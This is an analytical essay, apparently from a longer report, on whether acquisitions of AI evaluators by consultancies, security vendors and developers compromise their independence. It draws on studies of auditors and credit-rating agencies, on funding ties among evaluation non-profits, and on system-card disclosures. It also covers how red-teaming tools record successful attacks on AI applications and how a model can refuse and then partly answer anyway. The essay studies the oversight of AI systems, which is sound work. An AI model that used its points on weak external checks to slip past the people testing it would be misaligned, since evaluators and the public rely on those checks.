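*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) examined about 3,000 companies for signs that managers had adjusted profits to look better and that the auditor had let them. These signs included unusually large discretionary accruals and profits that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Accruals are accounting entries that record income or costs before cash changes hands, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. The discretionary part is what a statistical model can't explain by the company's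 ordinary business.

Both signs were more common at companies that paid their auditors more for consulting and other non-audit work, and less common at companies that paid more for the audit itself. Share prices also fell slightly on the day a company disclosed high non-audit fees, which suggests that investors trusted its accounts a little less.

*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined a much starker judgement, whether a company will survive the next year. An auditor that doubts it will should say so in a "going concern" opinion, which managers dread because it can frighten off lenders and customers. The study covered just over 1,100 companies in financial distress, about a hundred of which received such a warning for the first time. It found no significant link between non-audit fees and the likelihood of a warning. The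 paper concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the value of the extra fees.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different behaviour. An accrual is one of many small estimates, and an auditor who accepts a generous one can defend it as a matter of opinion. A missing going concern warning is obvious if the company collapses a few months later, and investors may sue the auditor. An auditor could easily accept a client's generous accruals but still insist on a going concern warning.

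The accruals measure may also explain part of the conflict. A company that is growing fast or reorganising is likely to buy more consulting and to have unusual-looking accruals, even if its auditor is honest. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the analysis on a similar set of companies but adjusted accruals for each company's performance. They no longer found that companies buying proportionally more consulting had inflated their profits.

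DeFond and colleagues had only about a hundred first-time warnings to study, so they could have missed a modest effect of consulting fees. In both studies, clients chose how much consulting to buy from their auditors, so other differences between the companies might explain the results.

The type of service also seems to matter. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied which companies later had to correct their published accounts. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor were less likely to make such corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful about the company from the tax work. Companies that paid their auditor for other services they did not describe were more likely to make them. The study found no consistent effect for the design of financial computer systems, a service that had particularly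 worried regulators.

AI evaluation involves both kinds of judgement. Announcing that a model has crossed a threshold is a stark decision, like issuing a going concern warning. Choosing which results go in the summary, or whether to call a model's help "limited" or "moderate", is more like accepting an accrual. The audit evidence suggests that commercial ties would affect the second kind more.

The first kind is more of a concern with AI evaluators than with auditors. DeFond and colleagues thought the risk of exposure and lawsuits had kept auditors honest. A company's collapse soon exposes its auditor, but an evaluator that wrongly cleared a model may never be found out. AI evaluators also have no long history of being sued by people who relied on their reports.

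### Credit ratings in India

Credit ratings also resemble capability evaluations in that the company being rated usually chooses and pays the agency. A rating is a forecast of whether the company will repay its debts, so researchers can later check it against what happened, which they can't do with most audit opinions.

*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used Indian disclosures of what companies paid rating agencies for other services. An agency that received such payments gave the company higher ratings than agencies that did not. The companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that the agencies were not giving higher ratings because they had learned something good about the companies through their other work. Both differences grew with the amount paid.

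This is stronger evidence than either of the 2002 audit studies. The comparison with agencies that had no extra income from the company makes the company's own qualities a less likely explanation for the higher rating, and the defaults make it hard to argue that the agencies with extra income simply knew more. But this was not an experiment. Companies chose which agency to hire for other work, and a weak company might have looked for one that was already inclined to be generous.

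Credit rating agencies' bias persisted even though defaults eventually expose bad ratings. A similar bias in AI evaluation would be harder to detect, because there is rarely a later event to check a finding against.

The auditors and rating agencies in these cases sold extra services to the company they were judging, which could cancel them at any time, whereas most of Accenture's Claude income presumably comes from other companies that want help using Claude. Anthropic can't cancel those contracts, so Accenture has less to fear from angering it. But Accenture's income also depends on how well Claude sells, while an auditor's consulting fees didn't depend on its client's sales. The studies of auditors and rating agencies provide little evidence about the pressure this creates. The rule that Ernst & Young broke concerns a more similar relationship, though one ruling can't show how often such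 relationships distort an evaluator's judgement.

### A security vendor can gain from alarm

A consultancy that deploys AI would generally like its evaluators to find little wrong. A security vendor may prefer the opposite, since fear of attacks sells protection. CrowdStrike, which has agreed to buy Dreadnode, earns its money from companies that want to defend themselves. Its interest would depend on what Dreadnode found:

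| Finding | Likely effect on the vendor's business |
|---|---|
| A frontier model can break into ordinary company networks | More companies want protection |
| A competing vendor's AI product has a serious flaw | Customers may switch to this vendor |
| The vendor's own product fails to stop an attack | Sales fall |
| A frontier model that the vendor uses in its own services is unsafe | The vendor may have to delay or change those services |
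| A frontier model can help make a pathogen | Little effect |

Only the first two rows give the vendor a reason to exaggerate. The next two give it a reason to stay quiet. CrowdStrike has reasons to do both, because it sells its own AI security models and also relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The last row explains why a vendor might let biological expertise decline, if it ever bought any, even with no wish to hide a finding.

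A vendor can exaggerate danger without reporting a false result. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but not fully hardened ones. If a firm that sold hardening published the same judgement, the statement would also serve as an advertisement, and readers would have trouble telling how much the firm's interest in sales had shaped the finding. A vendor could also test models against poorly defended networks, report truthfully that the models broke in, and leave customers with an inflated idea of the danger.

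A study of dentists provides some evidence of what happens when the person who diagnoses a problem also sells the treatment. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. In more than a quarter of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. The study had no comparison group of dentists who only gave diagnoses, so some of those recommendations may have been honest mistakes. Security vendors' customers should also be harder to mislead than a dental patient, because they are large companies with their own experts.

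The formula for evaluation quality leaves out false alarms, so it would not reveal this problem. In the earlier example of 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, about a third of the evaluator's alarms were true. Suppose a vendor buys that evaluator, gives it better tools and encourages it to report anything that looks alarming. If it reports 60% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 20% of the others, it raises 6 true alarms and 18 false ones. Its measured quality rises from 0.45 to 0.60, but only a quarter of its alarms are true.

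Whether that is worse depends on what the alarms lead to. Overlooking a model that helps with a devastating attack could do far more harm than needlessly restricting several harmless ones, so some overstatement may be tolerable. A vendor's warning is easiest to trust when the vendor sells nothing to fix the problem, or when its own product failed to stop it.

These pressures are still hypothetical for Dreadnode, which mostly tests business applications. CrowdStrike would be well qualified to judge what frontier models could do for attackers, and the pressures would matter more if it began publishing such judgements.

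### A developer that owns its competitors' testing tool

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises the problem of self-review, in which a company judges its own work. OpenAI is building Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that work inside companies. Frontier's early customers included the insurer State Farm and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web. A customer could now get both its agents and the test of their security from OpenAI.

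There is nothing wrong with a developer testing its own products, and OpenAI may do so better with Promptfoo's help. Webster and D'Angelo say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they will integrate their technology into OpenAI's models and infrastructure so that teams can catch weaknesses early. An outside firm could seldom get that close to the models. But this is still internal testing, and customers shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

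A test can also become less informative once a developer uses it in training. If OpenAI trains its models on Promptfoo's attacks, the models will learn to resist those attacks, but they may not become more secure in general. A customer who compared OpenAI's models with a competitor's on Promptfoo might then overestimate the difference in security. Other developers could also train against the public version of the tool, which would make the scores more equal but even less useful.

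The owner's competitors also worry about what they reveal to the evaluator. Promptfoo's platform records each successful attack on an application, analyses why it worked and uses that analysis to design the next attack. The records are therefore a list of the application's weaknesses. Teams at Anthropic and Google have used the tool, according to Promptfoo's website, and neither company would want OpenAI to have such a list for its products. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell competing tools for finding security flaws in software.

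OpenAI says Promptfoo will remain open source under its current licence, and Webster and D'Angelo add that it will keep supporting models from many companies. This answers much of the worry, because anyone can read an open-source tool's code to look for bias, and a company can run it on its own computers without sending the results to OpenAI. If OpenAI neglected the tool or made it favour its own models, outsiders could copy the last good version and develop it themselves. More than 248 people had contributed to the project before the sale, and some of them might have the skill and motive to do this.

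The promise is limited, however. Promptfoo also sold a platform to businesses, and an open licence for the basic tool doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish everything in that platform or to release new attacks to everyone at the same time. Promptfoo had 23 staff, and the people who knew the tool best went to OpenAI. Without them, volunteers might struggle to keep up with new kinds of attack. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI has biased the tool in its own favour, and users would probably notice a crude attempt. They would be slower to notice if OpenAI put less effort into attacks that worked well on its own models.

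A specialist in dangerous capabilities could not give the same reply. Its biological tests would be too dangerous to publish, so competitors couldn't inspect them or run their own copies. Much of its value also lies in its experts, who can't work for a competitor while OpenAI employs them full-time. If OpenAI bought Trail of Bits, Anthropic could keep using any software that Trail of Bits had released. But to have the same people test an unreleased Claude model, Anthropic would have to give a competitor's employees access to one of its most valuable secrets.

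A consultancy or security vendor that buys an evaluator has a reason to keep selling its evaluators' time to every developer that will pay, but an AI developer that buys one may stop it from working for other developers. If OpenAI owned an evaluator, for example, it might not offer to test Anthropic's models, and Anthropic would probably refuse if it did. The specialists could then become better at finding dangers in OpenAI's models while no longer looking for them in anyone else's.

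## Are a few large evaluators better or worse than many small ones?

When a consultancy buys a specialist evaluator, a small independent firm becomes part of a very large one. Accounting researchers have debated since 1981 whether size makes auditors more honest. DeAngelo argued that it does, in the same paper that defined audit quality, and based the argument on auditors' financial incentives rather than their character.

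### Why a large firm has more to lose

An auditor spends much of its first year with a client learning the client's business, so later years are more profitable. The client can threaten to switch auditors, which gives it some power over the auditor. But if the auditor gives in and its other clients find out, they may leave too. A firm with many clients therefore has more profit to lose if it is caught cheating, and it depends less on any one client.

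The earlier formula for when softening a report pays gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose an evaluator has n clients, each worth V, and would lose a fraction f of its other business if someone caught it. The loss L is then f × (n − 1) × V. V cancels out, and softening pays when

d > q × f × (n − 1)

where d is again the added chance of losing the client after a harsh report, and q is the chance of discovery. Take d as 20% and f as a half. An evaluator with three clients gains by softening unless the chance of discovery is above 20%. With 41 clients, anything above 1% is enough to deter it.

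Another advantage of large evaluators is that a harsh report puts a smaller share of their income at risk. If a small evaluator earned $4 million of its $10 million income from one developer, a harsh report would put 40% of its income at risk. For Accenture, the share would be about 0.3%, even if it received all of Anthropic's minimum of $200 million a year.

DeAngelo's argument assumes that the other clients would leave a dishonest firm. Companies want an auditor that investors trust, so many would probably leave. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so no AI evaluator can have 41 of them as clients. Most of a consultancy's clients buy other services, and a bank that hires Accenture to move its records to new software might not care that Accenture's evaluators had been lenient about a virology result. For a consultancy, n may be in the thousands, but f could be tiny.

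### The unit's income and the firm's

The people at Accenture who decide how to word an evaluation report will work in a particular unit, and that unit may depend heavily on one developer even if the firm does not.

Faculty had just over 400 people when Accenture bought it. At Accenture's average revenue per employee, they would bring in about $36 million a year. Even if they brought in four times as much, $144 million, from other clients, an extra $200 million from Anthropic would be 58% of the unit's income. That is a larger share than the small evaluator in the example gets from its biggest client. A manager whose bonus and promotion depend on the unit's results would have good reason to worry about losing Anthropic's business. The true share is unknown because neither company appears to have published the revenue from Accenture's evaluators.

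Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, looked for this problem in 499 American offices of the largest audit firms. They measured each client's importance by its sales, as a stand-in for its fees. Every client made up less than 0.2% of its audit firm's total client sales, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's total. Australian auditing guidance at the time suggested that no client should provide more than 15% of an office's fees.

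The offices were stricter with their most important clients. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, those that mattered more to their local office were more likely to receive a going concern warning. Important clients also had smaller accruals, which suggests auditors gave them less room to adjust their profits. Reynolds and Francis think auditors were protecting themselves, because a failed audit of a large company brings more publicity and larger lawsuits. They calculate that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of a company like General Motors would exceed any audit firm's yearly revenue.

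This is good evidence that dependence on a client doesn't always make an inspector lenient, though Francis had a stake in the question, of a kind familiar from AI evaluation. Francis held a professorship named after the audit firm KPMG and sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission while it was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. Fifteen months later Enron collapsed, and the scandal destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, whose Houston office had handled the account. One disaster doesn't overturn an average across thousands of companies, but it shows that a single office may be lenient even when the whole firm has an enormous amount to lose. AI evaluators also have much less to fear from lawsuits, one of the two risks that probably made the auditors strict.

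Other studies suggest that larger individual offices do better audits. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* finds that larger offices issued more going concern warnings and that their clients showed fewer signs of adjusted profits, even after allowing for client size. An office with many specialists can presumably train new staff better and get a second opinion more easily. An evaluation unit with ten virologists should have the same advantage over one with two.

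The closest thing to a test of takeovers comes from Andersen's fall in 2002, when other audit firms took over many of its local practices. *The Spillover Effect of Audit Firm Office Acquisition on the Audit Quality* compares offices that took over an Andersen practice with offices of the same firms that did not, and finds that audits of existing clients improved more at the acquiring offices. However, those offices gained colleagues who did the same job, while Faculty's evaluators mostly gained colleagues who do something else when Accenture bought the company. A merger of SecureBio with another biological evaluator would match the Andersen case much better.

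### What can go wrong with few suppliers

Several evaluators can catch problems that one would miss. In the earlier invented example, the small evaluator had a 45% chance of finding and reporting a real problem, and the large firm that bought it had a 42% chance. If three such small evaluators tested the same model independently, the chance that at least one would report the problem would be 1 − 0.55³, or 83%.

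That calculation favors small firms. If all three used the same tests and overlooked the same half of the problems, together they would report just under 50% of them. Separate firms can easily miss the same problems. Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science, for example, all helped write the same virology tasks. Three full evaluations also need about three times as many expert hours as one, which a field with so few specialists may be unable to supply. Splitting ten virologists among three firms could leave each firm worse at finding problems than a single team of ten.

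An evaluator with a conflict of interest is also harder to replace when there are few others. Several of the largest consultancies already help companies adopt Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so a developer looking for a consultancy without such ties would have few to choose from.

A firm may also decline the work because its lawyers think a cyber test is too risky, or because its managers prefer a health contract. If one of ten small evaluators declines, a developer can ask another, but if only one firm has the right chemists, the test may not happen. Demand for evaluators is also likely to grow because, according to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

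Scarcity does give evaluators one advantage, bargaining power. A developer that can choose among ten interchangeable evaluators can dismiss one for a harsh report or insist on a veto over publication, which is harder to do when it needs a particular team.

### Whether more competition would help

Letting companies choose among evaluators can backfire, as credit ratings show. A company selling a complex financial product can "shop" for ratings by asking several agencies what rating they would give, then paying for and publishing only the ratings it likes. In 2008 the president of Moody's Investors Service, one of the largest agencies, said that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired to rate it.

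*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes that remark and models the problem mathematically. In the model, half the investments are good and half are bad, and each agency gets an imperfect private signal about which is which. The agency sets a fee and proposes a rating, and the seller decides whether to buy it. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, and others take its ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on. An agency therefore inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the future profit it expects to lose by lying.

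A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the seller another chance at a good rating. Bolton and colleagues find that the extra chance has the larger effect under a broad range of assumptions, so investors and sellers together do better with one agency than with two. Agencies in their model are also more likely to inflate ratings for sellers who come back often, as nearly all of an AI evaluator's clients do.

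Shopping can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that a model is dangerous, and that each evaluator has an 80% chance of recognising this, with independent mistakes:

| Evaluators hired | Chance that at least one wrongly clears the model | Chance that at least one correctly flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 96% |
| 3 | 49% | 99% |
| 5 | 67% | More than 99.9% |

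A developer that hires five evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report is more than three times as likely to get a false all-clear as one that hires a single evaluator. If it has to publish all five reports, the public almost certainly gets a warning. So whether extra evaluators make the public safer or less safe depends on who decides which reports are published. Bolton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ratings, recommending that sellers pay before they see a rating and that every rating they request be made public.

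A developer can commission several red teams and describe whichever results it chooses in the system card, and readers may have no way of knowing how many teams it hired. No developer is publicly known to have picked favorable evaluations this way.

Competition may also weaken an evaluator's reasons to protect its reputation. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch, which challenged the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. The study compared industries where Fitch's share grew faster with those where it grew more slowly.

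Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies' ratings became higher and less useful for judging a bond's market value or predicting defaults. In one comparison, where Fitch had a small share, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

Ratings shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost all of these bonds whether or not the company paid them. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduced the profits each agency could expect in future, so each had less to lose by damaging its reputation. Those expected profits play the same role as DeAngelo's deposit.

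Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995, before most of the changes. But Bae, Kang and Wang studied the same market in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after adjusting for industry differences that the usual data don't capture. This casts serious doubt on the claim that competition inflated ratings, although it doesn't directly address whether ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

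Competition seems to work better when the people who use the information pay for it. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the work of share analysts, whom investors pay indirectly. In a theoretical model by Wang and Xu (2015), competition makes ratings worse when the rated company pays to have them published, but better when agencies can publish ratings without being asked. Agencies in the model report truthfully when a third party pays.

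Anyone with an account can try to get past a released model's safeguards and publish the result without the developer's invitation, so the developer can't suppress a bad finding by choosing a friendlier firm. More competition should therefore help with safeguard testing. It would help less with dangerous-capability evaluations, because a biologist can't test a model before release or use the version without safeguards unless the developer invites them.

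### How few outside evaluators there are

The choice between a few large evaluators and many small ones is somewhat theoretical, because outsiders do only a minority of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per system card.

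The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small group of foundations, companies and governments provides much of the funding. The paper found this funding significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. The overlap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show that any funder influenced a result.

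The map covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose, so it might omit a confidential test by Alice, for example. The 68% is a share of the number of evaluations, so a quick automated test counts as much as months of red-teaming. The map also includes many ordinary tests of skill, since system cards report those as well as tests for dangerous capabilities.

System cards leave out work published elsewhere after a model's release, which can be substantial. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports from developers and found 183 later sources on subjects such as bias and privacy. Outsiders therefore do more testing than system cards show, but much of it comes too late to affect the decision to release a model.

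Some developers get unusual control over the tests they fund. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability, from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns those questions and can see all the problems and solutions except 50 that Epoch holds back. A developer with the same access to a test for biological weapons risk could train its model to pass.

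Even the existing specialists rarely compete directly. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of the small private field, alongside government bodies in the United States and Britain, and add that these evaluators often concentrate on particular risks. A developer dissatisfied with SecureBio's virologists couldn't replace them with Irregular's cybersecurity experts. The market for evaluating any single danger may consist of one or two firms, so one takeover can change it a great deal.

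### Who funds the non-profits

Several non-profit evaluators depend on the same donors, some of whom have investments in AI companies. These evaluators may therefore not be fully independent, even though they have no shareholders and can refuse developers' fees.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces these ties among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that campaigns for independent evaluation. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The evaluators are also connected to each other. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if evaluators of oil or tobacco companies had similar funding.

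Much of the criticism concerns Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It is the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. In a social media post, Bass (2026) put the foundation's Anthropic shares at more than $7.7 billion and said METR could not risk harming the company. If that figure is right, a finding that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $770 million.

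There are personal ties too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. It found no evidence that his job had influenced any grants. According to Gyges, METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff.

METR does not appear to have answered these critics directly, but its published policies address part of their criticism. METR says it tries to avoid conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain. It also says it relies on a wide range of independent donors and can't accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. An earlier policy was less strict. According to METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, it was open to donations from individual employees within limits.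 Barnes has also said that METR had never accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations.

Given these policies, Bass is wrong to claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The link to Good Ventures is also weaker than the post suggests. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR has since sought other donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts.

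However, a ban on gifts from employees doesn't cover investors. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant of $548,000 to METR from Tallinn's money, including matching funds. That is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments METR raised in six months of 2026, so losing it would hardly affect METR. Anthropic's own rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate also doesn't cover equity held by their donors.

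Bak-Coleman quotes a better test from METR's conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. A donor who provides 1% of the budget probably wouldn't reduce trust that much, but many people would say that a donor who provided half of it and owned billions of dollars of the developer's shares would. Readers can apply the test only if they know how much each large donor gives and what shares it holds.

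The critics also disagree about how funding would bias evaluators. Bak-Coleman worries that evaluators only appear to provide oversight, which would make them too lenient. Bass says the same network profits from fear of AI, which would make evaluators too alarming. Either is possible, but a single report can't easily be both too lenient and too alarming, and neither critic shows that METR changed a particular finding.

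SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, is a useful comparison because Tallinn is its main funder. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, yet consistently ranked it first. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic deserved first place or whether SaferAI would have ranked it differently with another funder.

The more practical risk is that a few donors decide which evaluators exist. Ten small non-profits with the same funder may hire from the same circle and study the dangers that funder cares about, and all ten could shrink if the funder's priorities change. Income can also fall suddenly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and relied on savings to keep going. The tax filing doesn't explain the fall, and grants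 often arrive in large, irregular amounts.

Still, a grant usually leaves an evaluator freer than a developer's support does. A donor who dislikes a METR report can refuse the next grant, but a developer can end METR's access during the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who controlled the money, computing power and access to models in twelve African evaluation projects. It treated grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but credits from AI providers as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control these resources were at most partly independent.

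## Do published evaluations show any change after a takeover?

Nobody appears to have measured whether an AI evaluator's findings change after a takeover. The closest public evidence is a handful of system cards in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe work by Gryphon, Deloitte and Faculty. These cards show no clear change, but they are poorly suited to detecting one. Most of the evidence on how owners affect inspectors' reports comes from other industries.

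### What the system cards disclose

| System card | Evaluator named | What it did | How much of its findings appears | Its own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 (after Gryphon's sale) | Gryphon | Helped write questions and marking rubrics | OpenAI's scores only | None known |
| o1, December 2024 (after Gryphon's sale) | Gryphon | Found the experts behind 50 questions | OpenAI's scores only | None known |
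| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (after Gryphon's sale) | Deloitte | Wrote questions, graded a trial, red-teamed | Scores, and a few sentences on the red-teaming | None known |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (before Faculty's sale) | Faculty | Helped build tests and review the model's work | Scores and Anthropic's conclusions | None known |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 (after Gryphon's sale) | Gryphon | Helped write multiple-choice questions | OpenAI's scores only | None known |
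| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 (after both sales) | Deloitte | Red-teamed the model | A few lines | None known |

Accenture has no row because none of its findings appear to be public yet.

All three OpenAI cards credit Gryphon by its old name, although they came out after Deloitte had bought its assets. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), Gryphon helped design questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release. OpenAI then ran the trial, plotted the pass rates and rated the biological risk as low. The card describes METR's and Apollo's tests in a separate section on third-party assessments, which does not include Gryphon.

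OpenAI tested o1 with questions based on laboratory problems that experts recruited by Gryphon had faced in their careers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published more than fifteen months after the sale, still credited Gryphon with helping to create a different set of questions. Gryphon's staff may have written that set before the sale, so a card's date doesn't show who owned the evaluator when it did the work.

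Deloitte also had little opportunity to soften these results, because OpenAI produced the scores. OpenAI did change the expert baseline it presented with them. On what seems to be the same multiple-choice test, it compared o1 with the median expert, who scored 57%, but compared gpt-oss with an expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card, from May 2026, still lists a test with the same name after Gryphon's takeover.

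Deloitte had a larger part in testing Claude Opus 4. In the weapons-planning trial that it graded, participants scored 25% on average with only the internet and 63% with Opus 4, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought 5 or more would add significant risk. Deloitte also wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. The model beat human experts on 17 of them, below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

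Deloitte then red-teamed the model for three days and gave Anthropic a detailed report, which Anthropic summarised in a couple of sentences. The red-teamers saw substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but the model still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training, and released it with stricter safeguards.

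Deloitte, which had bought an evaluator a year earlier, contributed to an unwelcome finding that Anthropic published and acted on. This is evidence that a takeover doesn't necessarily silence evaluators, though it concerns only one model. Deloitte also had fewer ties to Anthropic then, since it did not announce its large deployment of Claude until October 2025. In June 2026, after that deal, Deloitte's panel still judged Mythos 5 more capable than the previous model. The published lines are too short to show whether the panel had become more guarded.

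Faculty was still independent when it worked on Opus 4. It helped build tests in which the model analysed and redesigned pathogens on a computer, and its specialists and Anthropic's staff reviewed the model's work together. The model scored clearly below the threshold of concern on four of the six tests. Anthropic didn't separate Faculty's judgement from its own, and there seems to be no similar account from after March 2026 to compare it with.

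One difference suggests less openness after the takeover. In 2023, Casagrande told a Senate forum in some detail what Gryphon had found in Anthropic's models, while Deloitte does not seem to have published any findings of its own about a model. But a single statement to senators is weak evidence of how open Gryphon was before the takeover.

### How SecureBio's reports compare

SecureBio, which has no parent company, has published much more about its tests of OpenAI's models. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio says it had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the developer's filter on biological content switched off. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience questioned the model for about 22 hours. They found that it sometimes refused a request and then supplied part of the answer anyway. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something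 sophisticated remained a critical concern. It said it had not systematically tested whether users could get past the safeguards.

Readers can judge whether 22 hours was enough, but not whether Deloitte's three days with Opus 4 were, because Anthropic did not say how many people took part or what they asked.

How much the public sees of an evaluator's work seems to depend more on whether the job was contracted or invited than on who owns the evaluator. SecureBio also supplied several of the biological tests for Opus 4, and there Anthropic reported and interpreted the results, just as it did for Deloitte's tests. Faculty, which was independent at the time, got no more space than Deloitte.

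A takeover could still affect which kind of work an evaluator seeks. SecureBio says it publishes its own report or statement, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It is unknown whether Deloitte has ever asked a developer for the right to publish its own report or statement.

### Why the cards can't settle the question

The models became more dangerous over the same period. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's biological risk as low in 2024, but its *GPT-5 System Card* treated the main reasoning model as High capability. Anthropic reported that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on SecureBio's virology test to comfortably beating them. An evaluator could therefore become less candid and still report more alarming findings each year.

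Anthropic also changed its tests. Its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists no uplift trial or expert red-teaming among the biological results, while its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two uplift trials and red-teaming by two groups. Accenture had not yet completed its purchase of Faculty, so the takeover is unlikely to explain either change. That February, Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety framework. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, the new version puts less weight on fixed thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk, some of which now appear in separate risk reports.

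The Mythos 5.1 card shows how a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. MCNAIR found that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given third parties a version to review for other risks. This was about six months after Accenture completed the Faculty deal. But Anthropic decides who reviews its models, and nothing suggests that Accenture influenced that choice.

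Deloitte updated its rubric between two rounds of the weapons-planning trial, and under the new version an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53. Revising a rubric is good practice when graders learn something, but a grader could also change what counts as a correct step to please a client.

The developer writes the card, so outsiders can't tell whether a mild summary reflects a mild report or a harsh one that the developer toned down. Anthropic said it shared its complete assessment of Opus 4 with its outside red-teamers and evaluators, so Deloitte probably knows whether the summary was fair.

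There are also very few cases to compare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for uplift trials by seven developers and found only Anthropic's. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. However, it assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, and was not designed to detect the effect of a takeover.

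### What evaluation reports usually leave out

Most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' conflicts of interest, so the omission is weak evidence that an evaluator's owner had something to hide. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers, non-profits and government institutes. Twelve gave details of the evaluators' expertise, and seven specified what access, time or computing power the evaluators had. Only three covered how the developer had selected the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly discussed the people whose scores served as a human baseline.

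All three were developers' own reports. The reports by METR and the British and American government institutes scored zero on this subject, so independent ownership did not guarantee disclosure either. Staufer and colleagues measured only what the reports covered, not how well the testing was done. No later survey seems to have repeated their count, although the 2026 map of who funds evaluations covers many more system cards.

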